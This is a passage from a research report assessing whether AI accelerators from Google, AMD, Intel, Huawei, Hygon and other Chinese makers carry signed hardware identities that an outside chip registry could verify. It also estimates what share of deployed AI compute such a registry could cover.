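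| TPU v5 and earlier | Titan chip in the server | Google | No | 4 |
| Trillium (sixth generation) | Titan chip in the server or on a board with the TPUs | Google | No | 4, possibly 3 |
| Ironwood (seventh generation) | As for Trillium; on-chip root of trust may have another | Google | No | 4, probably 3 |
| TPU 8tx (not yet available) | AMD host processor; TPU unclear | AMD for the host | Host only, as far as is known | Undecided |
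| Trainium2, Trainium3 | Nitro system | Amazon | Yes, but only the instance | 4 |
| Maia, MTIA | None documented | Unknown | No | 5 |

### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Until recently, almost all TPUs were in buildings that Google controlled. Customers can now install them in their own data centres, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), written by Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier AI developers, trading firms and universities, but Vahdat doesn't say how many of them host the chips themselves.

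An identity that only Google can check is more useful in those buildings than in Google's own, where Google is vouching for itself. When Google checks a TPU that belongs to a trading firm, it is a third party with its own records of what it delivered. If the firm had quietly sold 500 of its 2,000 TPUs, Google could notice that some machines had stopped responding, and a registrar could ask Google for the list. NVIDIA is in roughly the same position with its GPUs.

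Whether it works this way depends on how the machines are connected. Google's own servers must pass checks by its central systems before they can do production work. If customers' TPUs have the same requirement, Google should have an up-to-date record of them. But some customers, such as government agencies, may want machines with no connection to Google. Nobody would then routinely check those machines' identities, and without published tools and certificates the customer couldn't check them either. A customer who bought TPUs second-hand would have the same difficulty as the buyer of the two suspicious H100 cards, but with less documentation.

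Physical security is also weaker for TPUs that Google ships to customers. Google Cloud describes guarded data centres as the first layer of its defences, although it designs the hardware to stay secure without them. A customer who wanted to deceive Google could take as long as they liked to open the server. They might move a Titan chip to a different board, or leave it in place and remove the TPUs it was supposed to attest to. A key inside each TPU would make this harder, so it would be useful to know whether the shipped TPUs have one.

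Customers may eventually push Google to publish more. It is marketing the 8tx to governments and regulated companies, many of which will want proof that they can check without Google's help. NVIDIA made its certificates public for much the same commercial reason. If Google did publish more, a registry could benefit even if its operators had not requested it.

### How much is an operator's own check worth?

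An internal identity may be all a company needs to run its fleet. Google's systems keep a server out of production if its hardware and software don't match the expected configuration, and can withdraw approval for outdated firmware across the fleet. If a thief took a server or a supplier delivered a counterfeit, Google would have a good chance of finding out. Google also has a strong incentive to check carefully, because its business depends on the machines. A registrar who trusted Google could probably get a better inventory from its database than from months of inspections.

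Keeping the system internal also improves security, because Google doesn't have to accept challenges from outsiders, which would give attackers another way to attack it. Google also doesn't have to reveal how many machines it has or where they are, which competitors would like to know.

A registry exists partly for cases in which the operator might lie. Suppose an inspector visits a Google data centre to confirm that 10,000 declared TPUs are there. With NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the inspector could pick 100 at random, send each a nonce and check the answers against a root certificate obtained beforehand. With TPUs, the inspector could only ask Google's systems whether the 100 chips were genuine. The answer would be "yes" whether Google was honest or had tampered with the result, so the inspector would have to trust Google or find other evidence.

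One outside company, Apple, has obtained more than Google's assurances about machines in Google's data centres. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI on iPhone users' data, to Google's cloud, on a platform that Google Cloud (2026) says it built around its Titan chip with Intel and NVIDIA. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple's devices will trust only software Apple has approved, and that Apple will publish the programs and give researchers access to live machines. This concerns software and, as far as is known, doesn't involve TPUs, so it isn't a model for a chip registry. But it suggests that Google will accept outside checks when an important enough customer insists on them.

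Public certificates wouldn't solve the most serious problem, which is that an operator may not declare every chip. For NVIDIA's GPUs, a registrar can compare the number of chips registered with the number NVIDIA sold, and the buyer would find it hard to falsify both. Google designs, certifies and mostly operates its TPUs, so it controls both numbers. But the companies that fabricate and package TPUs for Google also know roughly how many they have made, and their records may be more useful for detecting hidden TPUs than a signature from each chip.

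## Do AMD and Intel accelerators have signed identities?

AMD's newest Instinct data-centre GPUs probably have signed identities, and Intel's Gaudi 2 can sign a random number that a user sends it. But neither company appears to have published the root certificate that an outsider would need to check these identities or signatures. There appears to be no public description of a signed identity for AMD's MI300X or MI325X.

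Like NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell their accelerators to other companies, which have a reason to want certificates they can check themselves. AMD already offers such certificates for its server processors, but that doesn't mean its GPUs have them.

### AMD's claims about its newer GPUs

AMD lists "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" as a security feature of the MI350 series in its MI355X datasheet, and says the feature verifies that a GPU is authentic. DICE derives keys from a secret unique to each device, so this is fairly good evidence that AMD gives these products individual keys. AMD (2026) makes the same claim in a brochure for the MI350P, a card for ordinary servers.

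"Platform-level" is ambiguous. The MI355X comes on a board with eight GPUs, and the phrase could mean that one key represents the whole board. AMD uses the same words for the MI350P, which is a single card. This is some evidence against that reading, though AMD may have reused the text. The key could also be in a separate chip on the card, like the CEC1712 on some A100s.

For the next-generation MI455X, AMD (2026) instead advertises "device-level" DICE identity and attestation, which suggests that each GPU has its own key. The MI455X goes into Helios, a 72-GPU rack that AMD describes as built from trays of four. If each GPU does have its own key, a registrar could collect 72 signatures from a full rack, whereas one key per tray would yield only 18 and leave the registrar relying on software to report how many GPUs each tray held.

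AMD expected large deployments of Helios to begin in the second half of 2026, so the MI455X can't yet be a big part of the installed base. The other GPU in the series, the MI430X, is due in 2027. In its launch announcement for both, AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but not device identity. Neither feature requires a device certificate. Two GPUs can agree on a temporary encryption key without one, but then neither has proof of what it is connected to.

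AMD's brochures and datasheet leave out most of what a registrar would need, including who signs the certificates, where to get the root, and whether the GPUs answer certificate requests over SPDM, the usual protocol. Without these details, someone with an MI355X wouldn't know where to send a nonce to check its identity. The MI350 series and the MI455X therefore belong in class 3 (verifiable only by the operator or vendor), though it isn't clear that even operators can check the identity.

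### The MI300X and MI325X

AMD's firmware release notes are the main public evidence on the two older GPUs. The notes for the MI300X (AMD, 2026) and the MI325X (AMD, 2025) both list a component called "ROT", which presumably stands for root of trust, but don't explain what it does. They list it with firmware for other parts of the eight-GPU board, so it may not run on the GPU itself.

The notes don't mention identities or certificates, but this is very weak evidence that the GPUs lack them. The notes for the MI350X and MI355X from AMD (2026) don't mention them either, and AMD advertises a DICE identity for those GPUs. (The MI350X notes do list a "SigningKeyID" of 20. Every customer who installs the release gets the same number, so it can't refer to a key unique to one GPU. It more likely identifies the key that AMD used to sign a configuration file.)

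AMD may also describe the identity in documents that it shares only with customers. It issued the first MI350X notes in March 2026 and revised them that month to remove a header about a non-disclosure agreement. A company that buys tens of thousands of these GPUs may know much more about their keys than the public does.

An independent security audit could reveal whether the MI300X has its own key. Microsoft reported that AMD was among the first companies to prototype publishing a short audit of this kind, for the MI300X, under OCP-SAFE, an Open Compute Project programme in which independent firms review the security of data-centre hardware. The MI300X doesn't necessarily contain Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, though Microsoft discusses it in the same announcement. Microsoft and its partners had introduced Caliptra only a year earlier, when AMD had probably finished most of the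 MI300X's design.

The MI300X and MI325X are in class 5 (no documented signed identity) for now. They seem about as likely as not to contain a key that AMD hasn't documented. None of these documents describes the security of the older MI250, so they give no basis for classifying it.

### AMD's certificates for server processors

AMD runs a public certificate service for its EPYC server processors. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each processor has a signing key unique to the chip and its firmware version. Anyone who knows the processor's hardware ID can download a certificate for this key, the chain up to AMD's root, and a list of revoked certificates. The IETF, an internet standards body, gives an example certificate for a processor from the "Milan" family, valid from April 2025 to April 2032.

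The service covers four families of EPYC processors and no Instinct GPUs. If a company registered a server with two EPYC processors and eight MI300Xs, then secretly sold the GPUs, both processors could still answer the registrar's challenge with valid signatures. The certificates are an example of a host identity, and an MI300X in such a server would move from class 5 to class 4 only because of the server's identity.

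A firmware update can change the key, as it can the H100's attestation key, so a registrar who used these certificates should also record the hardware ID. The registrar would still have to challenge the chip, as with NVIDIA's certificate service.

AMD's marketing of confidential computing could add to the confusion, because AMD recommends pairing the MI350P with an EPYC processor to protect data while a program is using it, which sounds like NVIDIA's CC mode. But the only mechanism AMD names is SEV, a feature of the processor. On its confidential AI page, AMD says that extending protection from the processor to accelerators and other devices is a key challenge, and points to an open standard called TDISP as part of the solution.

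In a white paper on EPYC's support for TDISP, AMD explains that a virtual machine can retrieve an attached device's identity and decide whether to trust it. A trusted device can then work directly in the virtual machine's private memory, which may speed up data transfers. If AMD offers this for Instinct, customers will need a way to check the GPU's certificate, which would give AMD the same commercial reason to publish a root certificate that NVIDIA had. This seems most likely to happen first with Helios, because AMD advertises it as keeping customers' models and data confidential.

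### An AMD card that supports SPDM but can't sign

AMD has published a detailed attestation interface for at least one accelerator, the Alveo MA35D, which processes video. *SPDM Attestation*, from AMD's subsidiary Xilinx, lists the commands the card accepts. A security chip or management controller in the server can request hashes of ten firmware images from the card, then compare them with reference values.

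However, the card doesn't support signatures or challenges, and the list has no command for retrieving a certificate. A counterfeit card could therefore return a copied set of hashes without the server detecting it. The card also reports a nine-byte "unique ID", but this is three firmware version numbers joined together, so every card with the same firmware has the same ID.

The MA35D shows that AMD is willing to document this kind of interface, but it is weak evidence about Instinct, which is a different product line.

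### How Gaudi 2 signs a challenge

The evidence for a signed identity is more detailed for Gaudi 2, an AI accelerator from Intel's subsidiary Habana Labs, than for any AMD accelerator. It comes from the code of the Linux driver. Liberman (2022), in *habanalabs/gaudi2*, added a request that works like this:

1. The user gives the driver a nonce.
2. The driver passes the nonce to firmware on the accelerator.
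3. The accelerator returns measurements from its start-up, a signed report that includes the nonce, the public key that verifies the signature, and a certificate for that key.

This is most of what a certificate registry needs. The request goes through the driver's ordinary device-information interface, and the code doesn't check for a confidential-computing mode, so a registrar could probably make the request while the accelerator was doing normal work.

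The main unknown is who signs the certificate, which the code doesn't show. It could be Intel, the supplier of a security chip, or the device itself, and a certificate signed by the device itself wouldn't prove who made the device. The reply has room for only 2,046 bytes of certificate data, so it may not include a whole chain. Anyone with a Gaudi 2 could learn more in a few minutes by making the request and reading the issuer's name. If the issuer is Intel, and Intel publishes the root and revocation data, Gaudi 2 could move from class 3 to class 1 (publicly verifiable in ordinary use).

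It is also unclear where the key is. Several field names in the reply match those used by the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard type of security chip. Haimovski (2023), in *accel/habanalabs/gaudi2*, refers to a signature by "the Trusted Platform device". This device could be a separate chip next to the accelerator, with the same weakness as the CEC1712, or a function built into Gaudi 2.

The nonce is 32 bits long, half the minimum that DMTF suggests for SPDM. That allows about 4.3 billion challenges. If a Gaudi 2 took a tenth of a second to sign each one, collecting every possible answer would take nearly 14 years, but a cheat could collect 1% of them in 50 days. They could then sell the accelerator and have a 1% chance of passing a single check. A registrar could cut that chance to one in a million by sending three random nonces.

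Haimovski's change added a second request, which returns a signature over the nonce and a block of information about the device. Airlie lists it among the driver changes merged for Linux 6.8, along with a fix for an information leak in Liberman's earlier function, so developers were still maintaining the feature more than a year after they introduced it. The reply to the second request contains the signature, public key and certificate, but not the device information that the accelerator signed, so a registrar would have to get exactly the same data some other way to check the signature. Liberman's request is easier to use because it returns the signed report.

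### Gaudi 3 and Intel's GPUs

Intel may well have kept this feature in Gaudi 3, the successor to Gaudi 2, but no public document appears to confirm it. Intel says in its guide to secure firmware that both accelerators have secure firmware turned on by default. The guide's example output for Gaudi 3 includes "Keys Present: Yes" and a list of five valid keys. The accelerator probably uses these keys to check firmware, and they could be the same in every unit.

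The guide doesn't mention a signed identity for Gaudi 2 either, even though the driver code describes one, so the omission is only weak evidence that Gaudi 3 lacks one. Gaudi 3 can probably (perhaps 75%) sign a challenge in much the same way as Gaudi 2, but it stays in class 5 until Intel documents this or someone tests it.

Intel already runs Trust Authority, the service that forwards evidence from NVIDIA GPUs to NVIDIA. It would be a natural place to offer public checks for Gaudi, and Intel could verify the Gaudi evidence itself.

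Intel's Data Center GPU Max and its newer GPUs are separate from the Gaudi line, so the Gaudi driver doesn't show what they contain. The table therefore leaves them unclassified, along with AMD's MI250.

| Model | Location of key | Public chain to a root? | Usable mode | Class | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Unclassified | None either way |
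| AMD MI300X, MI325X | None documented | None found | None documented | 5 | Weak; rests on gaps in public documents |
| AMD MI350X, MI355X, MI350P | GPU, card or board | None found | Not stated | 3 | Moderate for a key; weak for its location |
| AMD MI455X | Probably the GPU | None found | Not stated | 3 | Moderate; marketing material only |
| AMD MI430X (due 2027) | None documented | None found | None documented | 5 for now | Weak |
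| AMD Alveo MA35D | None documented | None found | Unsigned measurements only | 5 | Strong that its SPDM interface can't sign; weak that it has no key |
| AMD EPYC (host processor) | Processor | Yes | Confidential virtual machine | 4 for accelerators in the server | Strong |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | Accelerator or a separate security chip | None found; certificate issuer unknown | Probably ordinary use | 3 | Strong for signing; weak for who certifies the key |
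| Intel Gaudi 3 | None documented | None found | None documented | 5, probably 3 | Weak |
| Intel Data Center GPU Max and newer GPUs | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Unclassified | None either way |

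## Do Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators have signed identities?

Huawei's Ascend accelerators very probably have signed identities, though Huawei doesn't appear to have published the root certificate that an outsider would need to check them. Hygon's accelerators may be easier to check, because public code can download a certificate for an individual chip. There appears to be no public description of a signed identity for accelerators from Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlun or Moore Threads.

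So Chinese chips may have the hardware needed for a certificate registry. A bigger obstacle than hardware may be that the chipmaker and the registrar answer to rival governments.

### Huawei's description of Ascend

In a white paper on the security of its computing products, Huawei (2025) says its Ascend NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's term for its accelerators) have built-in hardware roots of trust that support secure boot and DICE. Of the two, only DICE implies a secret unique to each chip.

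The white paper also describes a confidential-computing system called NPU TEE, which keeps a customer's model and data in memory that the host server can't read. It uses the NPU's root of trust for attestation and generates a report containing the NPU's identity and security status. A related feature scrambles a model's weights so that only one specified NPU can restore them. That NPU must hold something that other NPUs don't, but this could be a value stored after the chip left the factory.

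These claims are about as strong as AMD's for the MI350 series and have similar gaps. Huawei refers to Ascend NPUs in general, so it is unclear whether the 910B and 910C, its main data-centre accelerators at the time, have every feature in the paper. It attributes one feature, a restriction on cluster-management software, to the "next-generation" Ascend platform, and some of the others may be new too. Huawei doesn't say who signs the NPU's certificate or whether attestation is on by default, and it warns customers that their purchase may not include everything described.

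"NPU identity" could also mean either that the report is signed with a key unique to the NPU, which is what a registrar wants, or that it just lists the NPU's ID number and is signed with some other key. Huawei notes that Ascend servers work with a standard TPM, which can sign reports about the server. If the TPM signed a report listing eight NPUs, the registrar would have only a host identity. A key unique to the NPU seems more likely for NPU TEE, because Huawei treats the NPU as the boundary of trust and the host as untrusted.

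It is also unclear whether Ascend chips sign attestations in ordinary use. Huawei mentions remote attestation twice, once as part of NPU TEE and once under "trusted computing", where it covers software measurements and doesn't seem to require a confidential mode. The second kind might let a registrar avoid the interruptions that Hopper GPUs require, but its signatures could come from a TPM rather than the Ascend chip.

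Huawei has a commercial reason to fill these gaps. It argues in the same paper that cloud customers can't verify their providers' privacy promises, and offers attestation as part of the solution. A customer who accepts that argument will want a root certificate, which Huawei may already supply privately.

### A certificate function for the Ascend 950

The best evidence for a particular current model is Huawei's driver documentation for the Atlas 350, a card with an Ascend 950 chip. Its *Interface List* includes functions for getting attestation evidence (dcmiv2_get_attest_evidence) and an attestation certificate (dcmiv2_get_attest_cert). They resemble the two functions in NVIDIA's management library that return a signed report and a certificate.

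The names don't show who issued the certificate or whether the caller can supply a nonce. Someone with two Atlas 350 cards could probably find out in an afternoon. They would request both certificates, read the issuer's name and compare the public keys. If the keys were the same, the certificate would identify the model, not the card. If the keys differed, the tester would request evidence with a fresh nonce, first with any confidential mode off and then with it on. A valid signature with the mode off would put the card in class 1 (publicly verifiable in ordinary use) if Huawei also published the root certificate and revocation data.

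A few other items in Huawei's software are probably unrelated to chip identity. The Atlas 350 has a function for revoking a "device sec key". Huawei's *dsmi common interface* (2025), a file from its driver code, groups revocation with software upgrades, so the function more likely retires keys that the chip uses to check old firmware rather than cancelling the chip's identity. Huawei's *CA Certificates* lists two root certificates that come with a tool for installing Ascend software. Their stated purpose is to verify software packages, so they can't show that Huawei made the chip running the software.

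Ascend chips also have a readable die ID, which identifies the piece of silicon itself. The driver file defines it as five integers, normally 160 bits in total, which is more than enough to give every chip a different number. The structure that holds it has no field for a nonce or a signature, so the die ID has the same weakness as any other serial number that software can read.

The 910B and 910C use an older set of driver functions. If that set also includes a function for requesting a certificate, the same afternoon of work on a 910B would answer much of what the white paper leaves open.

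### What the 910A experiments relied on

The evidence on the 910A, an older Ascend chip, comes from four researchers who rewrote parts of its firmware and added a form of confidential computing (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024, *ASCEND-CC*). *GUARDAIN*, a second paper by the same four researchers, describes what seems to be a revised version of the system. All four worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich, one of them while affiliated with ETH Zurich, so they were well placed to know what is in the chip. But the two papers amount to one piece of evidence, and it isn't independent of Huawei.

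The system depends on a security module inside the 910A. During manufacture, Huawei burns a root key into fuses that only this module can use, and the module derives fresh keys from it for each session. Dhar and colleagues describe the root key as an unforgeable identity that stops an attacker from impersonating a genuine NPU, but this only works if each chip has a different key.

The researchers then added about 2,000 lines of code to protect a model from the owner of the server it runs on. A session goes roughly like this:

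1. The model's owner and the user each agree on an encryption key with the NPU, exchanging messages through the untrusted server. The NPU also sends its signed firmware version.
2. The server copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted data into the NPU's memory.
3. The NPU's firmware cuts off the server's access to that memory.
4. The firmware checks that the server hasn't added, removed or reordered any steps in the computation. Otherwise, the server could insert a command that copied the model's weights into the output.
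5. The NPU decrypts the model and data, runs the model and encrypts the result.
6. The server regains access to the part of the memory that holds the encrypted result.

Step 1 is the one that matters for a registry, and the experiments tested it least. Dhar and colleagues mainly measured speed. A very small language model ran 16% slower on inputs of 50 tokens (word fragments) and 0.9% slower on inputs of 2,000. Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters generally slowed by less than 0.1%. These results suggest that an operator could leave such a system on permanently with little loss of speed, at least for a model that fits on one NPU. The prototype doesn't support several users on one chip, and the researchers expected that splitting a model across chips would need dedicated encryption hardware.

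Dhar and colleagues mostly assumed the certificates. In the earlier paper, they have the vendor sign the keys that the NPU derives, and in both papers they assume that the cloud company runs a certificate management system. In the later paper's tests, they used a key that the model's owner had already agreed on with the NPU. They don't report an outsider checking a certificate chain up to a Huawei root.

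The experiments changed the 910A's software but not its hardware, so 910As with ordinary firmware should also have the security module and the fused key. As with NVIDIA's A100, though, the standard firmware may never use that key to respond to an outsider. Huawei could perhaps add that ability in an update, but nobody else could easily do so, because the chip rejects firmware that Huawei hasn't signed.

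The 910B and 910C very likely have the key too (perhaps 90%), since it would be odd for Huawei to remove it from later chips while promoting their security. Their standard firmware can probably use the key to sign a report for a customer, but this is less certain (perhaps 65%) because it rests on the white paper's general claims about Ascend.

### Identities that belong to Huawei's servers

Huawei documents its servers' identities more fully than its accelerators' identities, and the two are easy to confuse. Many Ascend accelerators sit in servers with Kunpeng processors, which Huawei also designs. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, the Kunpeng processor has a "root public key" and a "root key" in its fuses. The root public key is presumably for checking firmware and could be the same in every processor. The root key is presumably the secret from which DICE derives the processor's own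 keys.

According to Huawei's instructions, a customer on a Kunpeng server can write a random 64-byte challenge to a file inside a confidential virtual machine and read back a report and a device certificate. This covers most of what a registry check needs, but the certificate, like AMD's for EPYC, identifies only the CPU.

Huawei's cloud service also has a host identity, which resembles Amazon's. Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* describes how a customer checks a signed document from the QingTian Hypervisor, the software that runs Huawei's virtual machines. Each cloud deployment has its own certificate authority, and certificates can change every hour. This is good security practice, but it makes the certificates useless as long-term identifiers for hardware. Huawei plans to extend the system to check each NPU's identity before admitting it to a protected cluster. The customer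 would then get one report for the whole cluster, and it is unclear whether they could trace it to individual chips.

Support for confidential computing is fairly strong evidence that an NVIDIA GPU has a certified key. It is weaker evidence for an Ascend card, because Huawei's CoDA system can connect an accelerator to a confidential virtual machine even if the accelerator has no security features of its own. CoDA does this by controlling the connection from the Kunpeng side. A server maker could therefore truthfully advertise confidential computing with an Ascend card that can't sign anything.

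### Hygon and the other chipmakers

Hygon makes server processors and a line of accelerators called DCUs. Public code for the DCU implements most of a registry check. The verifier picks a 64-byte value, and the DCU's driver returns an attestation report containing that value and a chip ID. The verifier's software confirms that the values match, downloads the certificate for that chip ID and uses it to verify the report. This resembles AMD's certificate service for EPYC CPUs.

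This may make Hygon's DCUs the easiest Chinese accelerators for an outsider to check. But the code doesn't show which models can produce a report, whether they need a confidential mode, or whether Hygon publishes a list of revoked certificates. For now, the DCU therefore belongs in class 3 (verifiable only by the operator or vendor), but a test on one card might move it to class 1 or 2.

T-Head designs chips for Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment* shows customers how to use a GPU with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The guide covers gn8v-tee rented machines and doesn't mention T-Head's accelerators. It shows that a Chinese cloud company sees demand for confidential computing on GPUs, but it isn't evidence that any T-Head chip contains a key.

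There appears to be no public account of a device certificate for Cambricon's AI accelerators, Baidu's Kunlun accelerators or Moore Threads' GPUs. All three stay in class 5 (no documented signed identity), as does T-Head.

These gaps are weak evidence that the chips have no keys. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, and Dhar and colleagues described its fused key five years later. In 2023, a cautious observer could easily have wrongly concluded that the chip had no identity.

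A company that wanted signatures from cards without usable keys could add a separate security chip. *一种对异构计算设备进行安全认证、密钥交换的方法及装置* (侯, 闫 and colleagues, 2025), a patent application from an Ant Group company and the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, proposes sealing the chip and an accelerator card inside one case. A sensor records whether anyone has opened the case, and the chip includes that record in its signed answer to a challenge. This would partly fix a weakness of the CEC1712 chip on some A100 cards, which is that the chip's identity might survive a change of GPU. However, a patent application doesn't show that anyone has built the device.

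| Accelerator | Evidence of a key in the accelerator | Public root certificate? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | Fused key described by Huawei researchers; signing for outsiders may need new firmware | None found | 3 |
| Ascend 910B, 910C | General claims about Ascend; inference from the 910A | None found | 3, by inference |
| Ascend 950 (Atlas 350 card) | Driver functions that return attestation evidence and a certificate | None found | 3, possibly 1 or 2 |
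| Hygon DCU | Public code that requests a report and downloads a certificate | Not confirmed | 3, possibly 1 or 2 |
| T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlun, Moore Threads | None documented | None found | 5 |

### Would a foreign registrar trust a Chinese root certificate?

If Huawei published a root certificate, revocation data and a command that takes a nonce, an Ascend 910C would be technically equivalent to an NVIDIA B200 for a registry's purposes. A registrar might need different software, since Chinese security products often use SM2, the country's own signature standard, but that would take little work.

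The registrar would still depend on Huawei's honesty. For example, an agreement might require a Chinese operator to declare 10,000 Ascend chips at one site and let an American inspector challenge all of them each month. Suppose the operator secretly moved 4,000 chips to another building. If Huawei had kept copies of those chips' private keys, it could load the keys onto an ordinary server at the declared site, and the inspector would still receive 10,000 valid signatures. Timing the replies wouldn't expose the move, because they would all come from the declared site.

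Without such copies, Huawei could certify 4,000 new keys and put them on the server. The inspector could catch this by recording each chip's public key on the first visit and refusing replacements. This would not detect copied keys, so the inspector would also have to enter the building and count the chips, or disconnect a few from the network and challenge them one at a time.

A secret key is harder to copy if the chip generates it itself, as Google's Titan does. Dhar and colleagues describe the vendor programming the 910A's key during manufacture, which suggests that Huawei's equipment handles the key at least briefly. Even if Huawei changed this process, a foreign government would have trouble confirming that the finished chips followed the new design.

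There is no public evidence that Huawei or NVIDIA has kept copies of its chips' keys. But a government could order even an ordinarily honest company under its jurisdiction to cheat, and would be most tempted to do so when the agreement mattered most. A Chinese inspector checking B200s in Texas would have the same worry about NVIDIA.

Huawei's certificates would be more convincing when its interests differ from the operator's, as Google's would be for TPUs in a customer's building. For example, if a data centre in a third country secretly resold some of its Ascend chips, Huawei would have little reason to help hide the sale. A registrar there could therefore reasonably rely on Huawei's root for routine checks.

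### The dispute over the H20

China's government has shown how it might react to a foreign system for identifying chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

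NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that nobody should add backdoors or kill switches to chips, because hackers could exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

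The H20 probably has an NVIDIA device certificate. A signed identity would help with the tracking that the lawmakers wanted, because a registrar who wants to locate a chip by timing its reply must first know which chip is replying. The regulator therefore had some reason to ask about the certificate, even without evidence that the H20 contained anything hidden. It isn't a backdoor, and the chip's signatures don't reveal its location.

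NVIDIA's denial is also hard to verify. Even if a Chinese laboratory monitored an H20 server's network traffic for months and found nothing suspicious, the closed firmware could still contain a dormant function. Huawei would have the same problem convincing an American regulator that Ascend has no such function.

Revocation might worry Chinese operators more than tracking does. If the US government ordered NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of every H20, a registry that followed NVIDIA's revocation service would reject all of them within about a day. The GPUs would probably keep running ordinary work, because the verifier checks certificates, not NVIDIA's driver. But customers who required attestation before sending their data would have to stop using those GPUs or ignore the revocation.

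## How much of today's AI compute could a certificate registry cover?

About 54% of the AI compute in service today is probably in chips that could prove their identity to an outsider while doing ordinary work. Including NVIDIA GPUs for which the procedure for proving identity is documented only in confidential computing (CC) mode raises the share to about 65%. Including chips that only their operator or vendor can check raises it to about 90%.

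All of these figures depend on whether NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, which make up most of the Blackwell generation, have certificates. The evidence that they do is indirect. If they do not, the 54% would fall to about 11%.

### Where the numbers come from

No company or government publishes a complete count of AI chips. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and breaks down chip sales by model and quarter. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A Blackwell GPU comes to about 2.5 H100-equivalents, an A100 to 0.32 and an H20 to 0.15.

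NVIDIA doesn't regularly disclose how many GPUs it sells, but it does report revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates sales by splitting each quarter's revenue among GPU models, using remarks from earnings calls, and dividing each share by an estimated price. The results are fairly close to figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, though they may understate Blackwell sales. Huang said NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his Blackwell figure equals 3 million GPUs. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells.

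The other estimates are less direct:

- For Google, Epoch starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs. It estimates how much of that revenue comes from Google, then divides by a price built up from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin.
- AMD reports its GPUs and server processors together, so Epoch has to estimate the split.
- Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.
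- For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 run from 200,000 Ascend chips to about 800,000.

Epoch's 90% intervals typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but Amazon's disclosure shows that errors can be larger. Before it, Epoch had inferred about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from data-centre evidence. Epoch cut that estimate in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

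### The formula and the count at the end of 2025

Coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, h_i\, s_i}{\sum_i n_i\, h_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of chips of family $i$ in service, $h_i$ is the H100-equivalents per chip, and $s_i$ is the share of those chips that could sign.

Epoch's model-by-model data for NVIDIA and Google stop around the start of November 2025. Voronoi's chart *Ranked*, which also uses H100-equivalents, puts shipments for the full fourth quarter at 2.96 million from NVIDIA, 976,000 from Google and 226,000 from AMD. The table below uses these figures to complete the year. It assumes that nearly all of NVIDIA's remaining sales were Blackwell GPUs and that all of AMD's fourth-quarter sales were from the MI350 series.

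| Family | Chips sold (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip | Compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 3.4 | 2.53 | 8.6 | Strict |
| NVIDIA H100, H200, H800 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 4.5 | Middle |
| NVIDIA H20 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Middle |
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.3 | Broad |
| NVIDIA A800 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.04 | None |
| Google Trillium and Ironwood | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Broad |
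| Older Google TPUs | 3.3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | None |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.9 | None |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.2 | None |
| AMD MI350 series | 0.15 | 2.4 | 0.35 | Broad |
| Older AMD Instinct | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | None |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.7 | Broad |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.04 | None |
| Total | 21.4 | 0.96 | 20.5 | |

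The total agrees with Epoch's own figure of about 20 million.

The strict figure counts only chips that an outsider could check in ordinary use, so $s$ is 1 for Blackwell and 0 for everything else. That gives 8.6 ÷ 20.5, or 42%. The middle figure is 65% because it also counts Hopper GPUs, for which NVIDIA clearly documents signing only in CC mode.

The broad figure, 86%, adds chips that only their operator or vendor could check. Including Trillium and Ironwood is generous because their documented key is in a separate Titan chip. The figure excludes Trainium because Amazon's signature belongs to a rented instance.

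Coverage is much lower by chip count. Blackwell GPUs had 42% of the compute but were only 16% of the chips. The middle figure falls to 44% of chips and the broad one to 69%. Older TPUs show the difference most clearly, since they are about as numerous as Blackwells but have less than a tenth of the computing power. A registrar worried about large training runs should care mostly about compute. Chip count matters more for the cost of a registry, since each chip needs its own entry and challenge.

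### Bringing the estimate up to date

Those figures are nearly a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5 times per year. If sales grew at that rate from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, they would come to about 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to 42 million by the end of September.

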